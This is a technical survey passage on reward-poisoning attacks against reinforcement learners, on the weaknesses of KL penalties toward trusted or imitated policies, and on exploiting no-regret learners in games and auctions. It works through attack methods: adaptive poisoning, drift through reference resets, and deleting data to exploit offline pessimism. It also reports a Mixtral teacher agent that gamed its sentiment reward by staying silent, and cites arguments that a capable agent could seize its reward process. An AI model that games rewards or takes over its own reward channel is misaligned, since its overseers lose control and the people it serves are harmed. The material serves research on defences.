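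An adaptive attack is faster because it can lead the agent to the states the attacker wants. A fixed attack often has to wait for random exploration to bring the agent to a remote state, which can take exponentially longer as the number of states grows. The adaptive attacker first rewards moves towards that state, teaches the agent the desired action there, and then turns to the next target without undoing the last. In a simulation of 100,000 steps, the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps before its target policy held, and the adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed about 30. Part of that difference comes from the larger Δ, but raising Δ helped the best fixed attacks only a little, while the best adaptive attack took 13 steps at Δ = 1. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones, so a strict limit on each reward change can remove the advantage of adapting even when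 it does not prevent the attack.

Experiments with neural networks show a similar pattern. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents in simulated control tasks without knowing how the agents learned or how the tasks worked. The attacker picked a policy at random, then lowered the reward either whenever the agent's action matched that policy or whenever it didn't. Small reductions had little effect. The damage grew with larger reductions, then levelled off once the agent had learned to avoid the penalised actions.

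As in the attacks of Rangi and colleagues, the attacker then rarely has to intervene. The attacks usually made agents learn much worse policies while corrupting only 0.5% to 20% of training steps. The attacked algorithms included PPO, which uses clipping to limit each update. Corrupting rewards at random steps had little effect in most cases, so which rewards the attacker changed mattered more than how many.

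### Comparing the remedies

A defence against drift has to compare the policy with something the attacker cannot gradually move. The main options are a total budget, a fixed reference policy, a stored earlier version and a test on data kept out of training.

An operator could set a budget for the learner's total movement, measured in total variation. Going from 1% to 99% then uses at least 0.98 of the budget, however the learner divides the change into steps. This works better than summing KL divergences, because that sum shrinks as the steps get smaller, as the twenty-update example shows. But ordinary fluctuation also uses up a total variation budget. A policy that moves back and forth by 0.01 uses a total of 1 over 100 updates with no net change, and once the budget runs out it can no longer learn. A corruption budget avoids this problem because it counts only the adversary's contribution,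 but a steady share of hostile users will eventually exceed any fixed budget.

A fixed reference stops the attack in the example at 12%, but it would also stop a real improvement there if the rare reply were the better one. Operators may therefore want to replace the reference from time to time, as some recipes for training language models do, but this lets the drift resume. If the operator resets the reference each time the policy has used its 0.2 nats, the harmful reply goes from 1% to 12% before the first reset, and four resets then take it to 37%, 68%, 94% and finally 99%. A reset is safe only if someone checks the new reference against a fixed standard.

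Trusted data can also act as a reference. iCaRL, a continual-learning method that Hu and Duan tested for comparison, stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into each new round of training. It did better under rare shifted attacks than a method that relied only on an update penalty, because the clean examples kept pulling the model back. It did much worse under frequent noise aimed at the model's most sensitive features. If a detector drew 80% of its data from a trusted store, an attacker who wrote all the rest would be limited to a shift of a quarter of a radius by Kloft and Laskov's formula. The detector would also be slow to follow real change, since most of its data would be old.

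Rollback undoes damage instead of preventing it, so it works only if the operator notices the attack and has kept a version from before it began. Task-to-task verification goes back only two tasks. That suits sudden attacks, but after a slow one both stored versions may be nearly as corrupted as the current model. In the twenty-update example, going back two steps from the tenth update lowers the probability of the harmful reply only from 50% to 36%. An operator who keeps every version can return to the first, but the chatbot then loses everything it has learned from honest users since.

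Held-out tests can detect the accumulated change. Suppose the operator gives the chatbot 100 test prompts after every update and stops training if it gives the harmful reply five or more times. The original policy would fail about once in 300 attempts. After three updates under attack, when the rate of harmful replies has reached 8.7%, the chatbot would have a 94% chance of failing. The operator has to keep this threshold fixed, however. If the operator instead compared each version only with the one before, the largest difference between consecutive versions would be about seven percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance in a sample of 100.

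A test can miss changes that it doesn't measure. In Hu and Duan's experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy on clean test pictures remained "deceptively stable" during the attacks, although the task-to-task score rose sharply. An attacker can also aim for a change that the test is unlikely to detect. If the chatbot misbehaves in response to only one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 100 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one that triggers it. Using a new random set after each update improves the odds of including such a prompt over time. If the set is fixed, an attacker who learns which prompts are in it can leave the chatbot's answers to them unchanged.

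## Does staying close to a trusted policy hold against a strong optimiser?

In the twenty-update example, a fixed cap on divergence from the original policy stopped the attack when harmful replies reached 12%. The cap worked because the original policy gave such replies only 1% of the time and the operator could measure divergence from it exactly. The people a designer trusts may never behave harmfully, but a program cannot calculate a KL divergence from a person. It calculates the divergence from a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a strong optimiser can exploit the difference between the model and the people it imitates.

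### Closeness to an imitation

Their simplest example is a coin that represents a trusted person's choice, where heads is a harmful action the person never takes. Limited data can't rule out heads, so an imitation learned from it gives heads a probability of, say, 0.1%. The KL divergence from the person to the imitation is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, which makes the imitation look nearly perfect. A trained policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

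Learning to imitate someone keeps only the first of these divergences small. It heavily penalises the imitation for ruling out something the person does, but hardly penalises it for giving a small probability to something the person never does. An optimiser allowed to diverge from the imitation by 1 nat can then raise the probability of the harmful act from 0.1% to about 22%.

### Why a new situation gives the optimiser an opening

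The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that predicts the person's behaviour by taking a weighted average of every computable hypothesis about it. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and the weights change as data arrive. No real computer can run this method, known as Solomonoff induction, but it represents an extremely careful and open-minded learner.

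Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every program that predicts the person's actions, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. The second program needs Δ extra bits, mainly to describe E, the reward function and a search for high-reward actions, so it starts with about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. No amount of data from before E can change that ratio, because the two programs' predictions are identical until then.

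When E does happen, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-seeking actions. The imitator must therefore give any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a reward-seeking policy π gives it, and so

KL(π‖imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2.

If Δ is 30 bits, the bound is about 20.8 nats. This bound covers the rest of the agent's life, so the average divergence per action shrinks towards zero the longer the agent acts. The agent can also imitate people until E happens, using none of the allowed divergence, and then switch to π. These results don't depend on how the people behaved, so they hold even if the people would never have acted like π.

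The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues expect that it often is, because a sufficiently capable agent could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that supplies it. Someone who thinks the reward function is safe to maximise has no reason to add the penalty.

More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and it matters only because events that have already happened can no longer serve as E, which leaves fewer simple ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. This is because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, a chatbot that has seen a billion messages has never seen "the trillionth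 message", which takes only a few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. The reference policy was Mixtral before any reinforcement learning.

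The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty for each token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for each conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages, because the student tends to send one back and the scoring model gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few messages to establish the silence, and then needed very little to maintain it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the agent did not have enough budget to change the spacing and only partly succeeded in keeping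 the student silent.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. When the researchers doubled the conversation length without changing the total budget, the average divergence per token halved. Yet the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A per-token limit can therefore mislead readers about how much behaviour has changed.

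As noted earlier, 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, as in the coin example. They based this judgement on what they expect the training data to contain and did not measure it.

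The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimiser steering an imitation towards silence, a simple behaviour that people rarely show. Silence would be simple whatever the reward was, so the result does not show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. The evidence also comes from six agents on one task, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

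### Rewards with rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that some errors in the reward let an optimiser succeed with almost no KL budget. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Very large errors are then rare, but much less rare than they would be under a normal distribution.

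Their construction changes the reference policy in one way. It picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of outcomes whose error exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c. The average error then rises by at least about c, since outcomes worth more than t now occur with probability c/t. For large t, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / Pr(X > t) ),

where Pr(X > t) is the original probability of so large an error. The table shows what happens with c = 10 for a heavy-tailed error, with Pr(X > t) = 1/t³, and a light-tailed one, with Pr(X > t) = exp(−t).

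| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Heavy tail: gain in average reward | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: gain in average reward | Light tail: KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.1 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence falls towards zero. A larger c gives a larger gain, and a high enough threshold makes the divergence needed for that gain small too, so the measured reward can grow arbitrarily large under any KL limit above zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels the reduction from raising the threshold. Raising that average by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats.

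The true value V hardly changes. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference all but 0.001% of the time, and such a small divergence cannot raise the average of V much if V has a light tail. "Catastrophic" here means the policy does no better than the reference despite an enormous measured reward. The proof does not show that the policy does worse than the reference, or that training will find such a policy, which is only one of many with a high score.

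To look for heavy-tailed errors in a real reward model, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but a policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the trusted policy by about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 in average reward. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so a stronger optimiser might find larger errors.

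Light-tailed errors are not enough to make optimisation safe. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value as far as the designer likes. But if the reward model makes large errors only about mediocre answers, those answers get the highest scores, even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why stronger optimisation eventually made results worse in earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues.

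A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed construction. An attacker can supply the heavy tail to a chatbot that accepts any number as a rating, but not to one that accepts only ratings from −1 to +1. The designer has to cap each reward separately. Capping only the average makes the problem worse, because once the average is near its cap, the policy gains more by reducing its divergence, which it does most easily by relying on rarer and larger errors. A cap also discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose capped reward gives it no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Nor does a cap solve the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, since their theorem and their experiment with the silent teacher both assume rewards between 0 and 1.

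### Coverage collapse

A penalty for deviating from the reference policy can also fail to preserve what that policy does well. Huang and colleagues prove this with an example that has one prompt and three kinds of response. The best response earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives it with probability 1/6. A second response earns slightly less, 1 − 3ε, and has probability 1/3. The remaining probability of 1/2 is spread evenly over at least 1/ε responses that earn 0.

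The policy keeps an adjustable score for each response and favours those with high scores. Leaving the penalty aside, each update changes a response's score by

learning rate × probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward starts at about 0.5, so both good responses beat it by about the same amount. But the second is twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast. Each useless response is so rare that its score barely moves, which leaves plenty of time for the second response to become much more likely than the best one. By the time the useless responses have lost most of their probability, the average reward is close to 1. The best response is now rare and only slightly better than average, so its score hardly moves.

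Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. If ε is 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion. The average reward rises throughout this decline, so an operator who watched only the reward would see steady progress. With a learning rate of 0.2, the highest their proof allows, the policy then needs more than 50 billion updates to get within ε of the best reward and stay there. The second response earns only 0.0003 less reward, but the best response could also be better in ways that the reward does not capture.

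The penalty does little to prevent the collapse. Its weight τ can be at most about 0.0002 if the policy is to get within ε of the best reward. A response that has become rarer than it was under the reference gets a bonus of τ times the logarithm of how much rarer it is. When the best response is ten billion times rarer, the bonus is still only 0.005, and the policy learns from it slowly because each update is also multiplied by the response's tiny probability. The KL divergence is also taken in the direction that averages over the trained policy's responses, so it can stay small even when the policy drops a response entirely. If the policy eliminates a response that the reference gives one time in six, the divergence can be as low as −ln(5/6), or 0.18 nats.

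Resetting the reference to the latest policy at the start of each training stage allows a much stronger penalty. If the learner solves a stage exactly, it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The highest-reward response therefore becomes more likely relative to every other response from the first stage.

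In a numerical example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, a learner with a fixed reference took 7,364 updates to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 updates cut this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 cut it to 520.

### Do resets let drift back in?

The same formula shows that they do. After n stages, the policy is proportional to

π₀(a) · exp( n · r(a)/τ ),

where π₀ is the original reference. This is the policy that a single stage would produce with a penalty n times weaker. In the earlier example, hostile users had taught a chatbot that insults earn the highest reward, and a penalty of τ = 1 kept insults to 0.2% of openings. If the operator resets the reference after each stage, insults reach 2.6% after five stages, 27% after ten and 98% after twenty.

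Huang and colleagues prove that, with resets, the policy approaches the highest possible reward no matter how strong the penalty is. They assume that the reward is the true goal and do not consider an adversary. An honest designer wants this guarantee, but if an attacker falsifies the feedback, the policy approaches whatever the attacker has chosen to reward.

An operator could use resets to speed up training and stop when the divergence from the original policy reaches a fixed cap. In the insult example, the cap would stop the drift. But its protection would again depend on how well the original policy represents the people it imitates, and on whether the reward has enormous errors.

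### Turning an offline learner's pessimism against it

An offline learner stays close to its data by lowering its value estimates for actions that the data rarely contain. An attacker can therefore make the learner reject a good action by making that action rarer in the data.

Suppose that in one uncommon situation a chatbot's logs contain 100 helpful replies with an average reward of 0.8 and 100 evasive ones with an average of 0.6. The count-based penalty described earlier, set to allow a 5% chance of error, lowers each estimate by 0.15, so the chatbot chooses the helpful reply, at 0.65 against 0.45. An attacker then deletes 85 of the helpful replies. The other 15 still average 0.8, but their penalty rises to 0.38, which lowers their estimate to 0.42, and the chatbot chooses the evasive reply. A learner that compared plain averages would still choose the helpful one. If the logs contain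 a million records, the attacker has deleted fewer than one in ten thousand and falsified none.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that reduces how well a dataset covers the sequences of decisions a policy needs. The attacker contributes to a shared dataset and wants the trained agent to earn as little reward as possible. To avoid detection, the attacker alters few records and changes each as little as possible. The attacker must be able to train an agent on the data but needs no expertise in robotics or driving.

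Such attacks now require less knowledge of the victim. *COPA* (2022), which proposed a certified defence for offline agents, listed the open problem of poisoning a dataset without knowing which algorithm would learn from it. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) then presented what it describes as the first black-box attack of this kind, which alters only the rewards.

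Attackers have also become more selective. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for applying a rigid limit to each record, and instead distributes a single budget across the dataset. A defender who checks only whether any one record has changed too much may therefore miss this kind of attack.

### Imitators that ask for help

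Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, instead of averaging them. Suppose three hypotheses give a reply probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and give the only alternative 40%, 30% and 20%. The imitator gives the first reply 60% of the time and the alternative 20% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

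If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the person, so limiting its distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the person. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so the penalty for that action is infinite. If the imitator considered the correct hypothesis from the start, the designer can make it as likely as desired that this hypothesis stays in the set for ever by making the set large enough.

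The drawback is that someone has to be available to help. The sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare, but this may take a long time. A probability that shrank like 1/t^0.34 would satisfy the guarantee but still be almost 1% after a million steps. An attacker could also keep the helpers busy by repeatedly creating unfamiliar situations. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest training several models and comparing their predictions, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis.

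Ordinary neural imitators can fail in the opposite direction by becoming overconfident in situations far from their examples, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. In the earlier steering example, a gap of 0.3 between two policies' average actions gave a penalty of 0.18 nats at a standard deviation of 0.5. At 0.01, the same gap would give a penalty of 450 nats. The penalty then forces the agent to copy the imitator's bad guess, and training becomes slow or unstable.

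Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural imitator with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes more uncertain farther from its data, and their agents learned much better on simulated walking and hand-control tasks. This fix conflicts with the concerns of Cohen and colleagues, because an uncertain imitator gives an optimiser more freedom in situations where nobody has demonstrated safe behaviour. An agent that asks for help avoids this conflict because it stops when the imitator is uncertain.

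*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* proposes an agent that accounts for the possibility of a very large loss. Once it expects high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might lead to that loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. The agent's average performance approaches that of its best mentor. It also never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so, but an outsider still could.

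### Other ways to measure distance

Replacing KL divergence with total variation makes the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference imitates the trusted person perfectly. A quantilizer's cap on each probability ratio is safer than a KL limit because it keeps very rare actions rare. But neither limit can make good use of a reward with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues show that under fairly general conditions, selecting only outcomes whose measured reward exceeds a very high threshold also brings no true benefit.

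Kwa and colleagues cite another proposal, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, that penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each state instead of changes in its actions. This penalty can detect a small change in actions that has large consequences, but it also fails under the heavy-tailed construction.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to individual tokens, so that behaviour has to look normal at every scale, but noted that the idea would need testing. A summary discards information, so the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts if both come from the same pair of policies. The idea could therefore help only if the summaries had their own budget or a more accurate reference.

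### Chance errors and deliberate search

These proposals reflect a disagreement among AI safety researchers in online forums about what a KL budget can do. Sceptics say it protects against random errors but not against an optimiser, because every safe policy may have an unsafe one nearby that differs only in a small part of its behaviour.

Suppose a policy chooses among a million behaviours with equal probability and one of them is dangerous. A change that favours some behaviours at random leaves the expected probability of the dangerous one at one in a million, whatever the budget, because the probabilities must still sum to one. An optimiser that targets the dangerous behaviour can raise its probability to about 9.5% with a budget of 1 nat. The change can also be hard to notice in the text. If one early sentence commits an agent to a harmful plan and the reference would write that sentence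 1% of the time, making it certain requires a budget of 4.6 nats, and everything after it can be exactly what the reference would have written.

Defenders of gradual change reply that small steps with testing between them are much safer than one large step into something unprecedented. They add that a language model learns most of its concepts by predicting text, before reinforcement learning makes it more goal-directed, so a small budget should leave those concepts largely intact. The sceptics partly accept this, but suspect that training changes the concepts most closely tied to the agent's goals more than the others. The defenders' argument gives reason to expect that ordinary training will not steer towards the dangerous policy nearby. The argument is weaker when an adversary supplies the rewards, because the adversary can use them to steer training towards that policy.

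## Can an adversary profit from an agent that changes slowly?

If an agent changes slowly, an adversary can behave one way until the agent has adapted, then switch and profit until the agent catches up. Slow updates also delay recovery from poisoning, but an adversary who switches behavior does not need to falsify any of the agent's rewards.

### Learners that rely on running totals

Game theorists study this problem in repeated games, in which a learner and an opponent choose their actions at the same time in each round. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) identified a large class of learners that an opponent can exploit, called mean-based learners. A mean-based learner favours whichever action has done best on average so far. For each action, it keeps a running total of what that action would have earned if the learner had played it in every round. Over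 a game of T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total trails another's by more than γT, it plays the trailing action with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

Multiplicative weights, one of the most widely used learning algorithms, fits this description. It plays each action with a probability proportional to

exp( η · running total ),

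where η is the learning rate. An action that trails the leader by D therefore has a probability of at most exp(−ηD). With η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, an action that trails by 400 has a probability of at most exp(−4), or 1.8%, so the definition holds for γ = 0.04. With η = 0.001 and a million rounds, it holds for γ = 0.006.

Multiplicative weights also limits how far each update can move the policy. Each round, it chooses the policy that maximizes expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, where τ = 1/η. If rewards lie between −1 and +1 and η is 0.01, one round can change the odds between two actions by at most about 2%.

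The algorithm is a no-regret learner, which means that its regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, even if an opponent chooses the rewards.

### What an opponent can earn by committing

To tell whether an opponent profits from the learner's slowness, we need to know what the opponent could earn otherwise. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, to which the other player gives a best reply. If several replies are equally good for that player, it chooses the one that is best for the opponent.

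Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent plays the strategy it would commit to, adjusted slightly to break ties, and waits for the learner to find the best reply. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learner manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that does not vanish as the number of rounds grows.

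### Top for half the game, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues use a game to show that an opponent can manipulate mean-based learners. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column, and each cell lists the opponent's payoff first. The payoff of 0.1 stands in for √γ in their proof, a quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
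| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. It can't earn a positive average payoff by committing to a fixed strategy. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, the opponent averages at most 0 when the learner plays Right and always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

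Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the opponent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest running total.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner plays next | Opponent's earnings so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 25 | −250 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
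| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Game over | 900 |

For the first 500 rounds, the opponent earns nothing, but it drives Mid's total down to −500. When it switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best reply, worth 1 per round, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to make up its deficit. Left loses its small lead 50 rounds after the switch, so the learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds and the opponent earns 2 in each of them.

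The opponent averages 0.9 per round, and this average approaches 1 as the payoff of 0.1 shrinks. Multiplicative weights is slower to favor Left or Right at the start, when their totals are close. The opponent earns about 0.73 per round over 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01, and about 0.88 per round over a million rounds with η = 0.001.

The opponent profits because the learner has a long memory. If the learner added up only its last 50 rounds, it would start playing Mid about 25 rounds after the switch, and the opponent would lose about 900 over the whole game with the same schedule. The opponent can profit even if the learner doesn't change in small steps, since the learner in the table moves from Left to Right in a single round. Small steps matter because a learner such as multiplicative weights accumulates them, so a lead that took 500 rounds to build takes many rounds to undo.

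The opponent's schedule is fixed in advance and works against any mean-based learner in a long enough game, so the opponent doesn't need to watch the learner either.

### When the trick fails

Deng and colleagues also prove that an opponent cannot do significantly better than the Stackelberg value in three cases.

In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as its best single reply to the opponent's average behaviour would have earned, so the opponent earns no more than it would have by committing to that average behaviour from the start. Exploiting an agent that changes slowly therefore requires interests that partly overlap with the agent's. A vandal who only wants to lower a chatbot's reward is in a worse position to do this than a customer who wants something from it.

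The other two cases depend on a stricter form of regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed action. Swap regret asks how much the learner would have gained by following a rule such as "every time I played Right, play Mid instead", with a separate replacement allowed for each action:

swap regret = max over π of Σ over t of [ r_t(π(a_t)) − r_t(a_t) ],

where a_t is the action the learner took in round t, r_t gives the reward for each action in that round, and π assigns a replacement to every action.

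In the 1,000-round game, the learner's ordinary regret is zero. It gained 50 from Left while the opponent played Top, lost 50 before it gave up Left, and earned nothing from Right. No fixed action would have earned more than 0. But the opponent played Bottom in all 450 rounds when the learner played Right, so replacing Right with Mid would have earned 450.

A learner with no swap regret, meaning that its swap regret per round shrinks to zero, cannot keep making this mistake. If we average the opponent's behaviour over all the rounds in which the learner plays some action b, then b must be close to the best reply to that average, because otherwise replacing it would bring a lasting gain. The opponent could have committed to the same average and received the same reply, so it can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. This is true for every action b, so it is true for the whole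 game.

With only two actions, every no-regret learner also has no swap regret. The replacement rules are to always play the first action, to always play the second, or to exchange the two, and the gain from exchanging is the sum of the gains from the other two. A no-regret chatbot that only chooses between a compliment and a plain greeting is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation, but adding a third option can make it vulnerable.

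Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret learner into one with no swap regret. A designer can therefore block the trick without discarding the learner's history, by comparing each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the learner used that action.

### Free samples, then high prices

The same trick works in auctions. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers a buyer one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. With a fixed price, the seller earns at most 0.25 per round on average, and prices of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 all achieve this.

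Suppose instead that the buyer may bid 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which wins the item. The item is free for the first half of the game, and then the price is 1. A mean-based buyer keeps separate totals for each value the item can have:

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never pays more than it is worth, so it always bids 1.
- When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer gains 0.5 per round in the first half and loses 0.5 per round in the second. Its total reaches zero only at the end, so it keeps buying.
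- When the item is worth 0.25, the buyer gains 0.25 per round and then loses 0.75, so it stops two-thirds of the way through the game.

The seller earns a third of a unit per round instead of a quarter. With a larger menu of bids, it can earn almost the full average value of the item, 0.5 per round, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

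Braverman and colleagues call the full version of this auction unnatural because it requires buyers to consider bidding more than the item is worth. A buyer that never overbids is better protected, though the seller can still earn about 0.29 per round in the example. Braverman and colleagues also give a remedy, similar to removing swap regret, in which the buyer also learns by comparing its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does for other values. When the item was worth 0.5, for example, the buyer would have done better to bid as it did when the item was worth 0.25 and stop buying earlier. Against a buyer that learns this way, the seller earns little more than it would from the best fixed price.

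Braverman and colleagues argue that paying twice what an item is worth, again and again, is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer cannot tell whether high prices are permanent or a brief anomaly.

### How serious is the threat?

The best manipulation may be too hard to find. Deng and colleagues described the opponent's problem as steering the learner's running totals through a space with one dimension per action, and left open how to solve it. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, any efficient method used against multiplicative weights must sometimes fall short of the best possible earnings by a constant amount per round. Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which all distances are 1 or 2, as a game. *The Complexity of Strategizing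 Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) also studies how hard it is to plan a whole sequence of moves against a known learner, and contrasts this with the Stackelberg value, which is easy to compute.

This result offers a defender little protection, because an attacker only has to beat the Stackelberg value, and a schedule as simple as Top then Bottom can do that. The constant may also be tiny, because the travelling salesman result behind the proof rules out only guarantees of coming within about 0.2% of the shortest route. The number of actions in the proof grows with the length of the game. Assos and colleagues also list efficient methods for several special cases, including auctions and games in which each player has two actions.

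Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, question whether the opponent harms the learner. They calculate that a mean-based learner's regret per round shrinks to zero in Deng and colleagues' game, so they call such learners "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable. The worked example supports them, because the learner earns 0 in total, the same as if the opponent had committed to its best strategy. Compared with that outcome, the opponent's 900 did not reduce the learner's earnings.

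Sometimes the learner even benefits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two competing sellers, one of which sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm while the other optimises against it. Customers end up paying well above the competitive price, and both sellers earn a constant fraction of what a monopolist would.

In the auction, however, the buyer can lose. At a fixed price of 0.25, it would keep an average of 0.25 per round. The free samples followed by high prices leave it with 0.125, and the full version of the scheme leaves it with almost nothing. The buyer has no regret in any of these cases. No regret means only that no single action would have done better against the same sequence of moves. The opponent chose that sequence knowing how the learner behaves, so a learner with no regret can still be harmed.

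### Learning a false pattern too quickly

An agent that adapts quickly avoids the long lag of a slow one, but an opponent can teach it a false pattern in fewer rounds. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until a stranger agrees to play for money and then plays well. The paper models the victim as a learner whose behaviour depends on how often the opponent has taken each action. Slow learners can also be deceived this way.

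In matching pennies, an agent that adapts quickly can lose far more than one that changes slowly. Each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. Suppose the agent always copies the side that its opponent has shown more often in the last 11 rounds. An opponent who knows this rule can show the other side every time and win every round of a 10,000-round game. If the agent instead uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01, the standard regret bound limits any opponent to about 120 points over the same number of rounds. The small steps keep the agent from relying too heavily on a pattern that the opponent is about to break.

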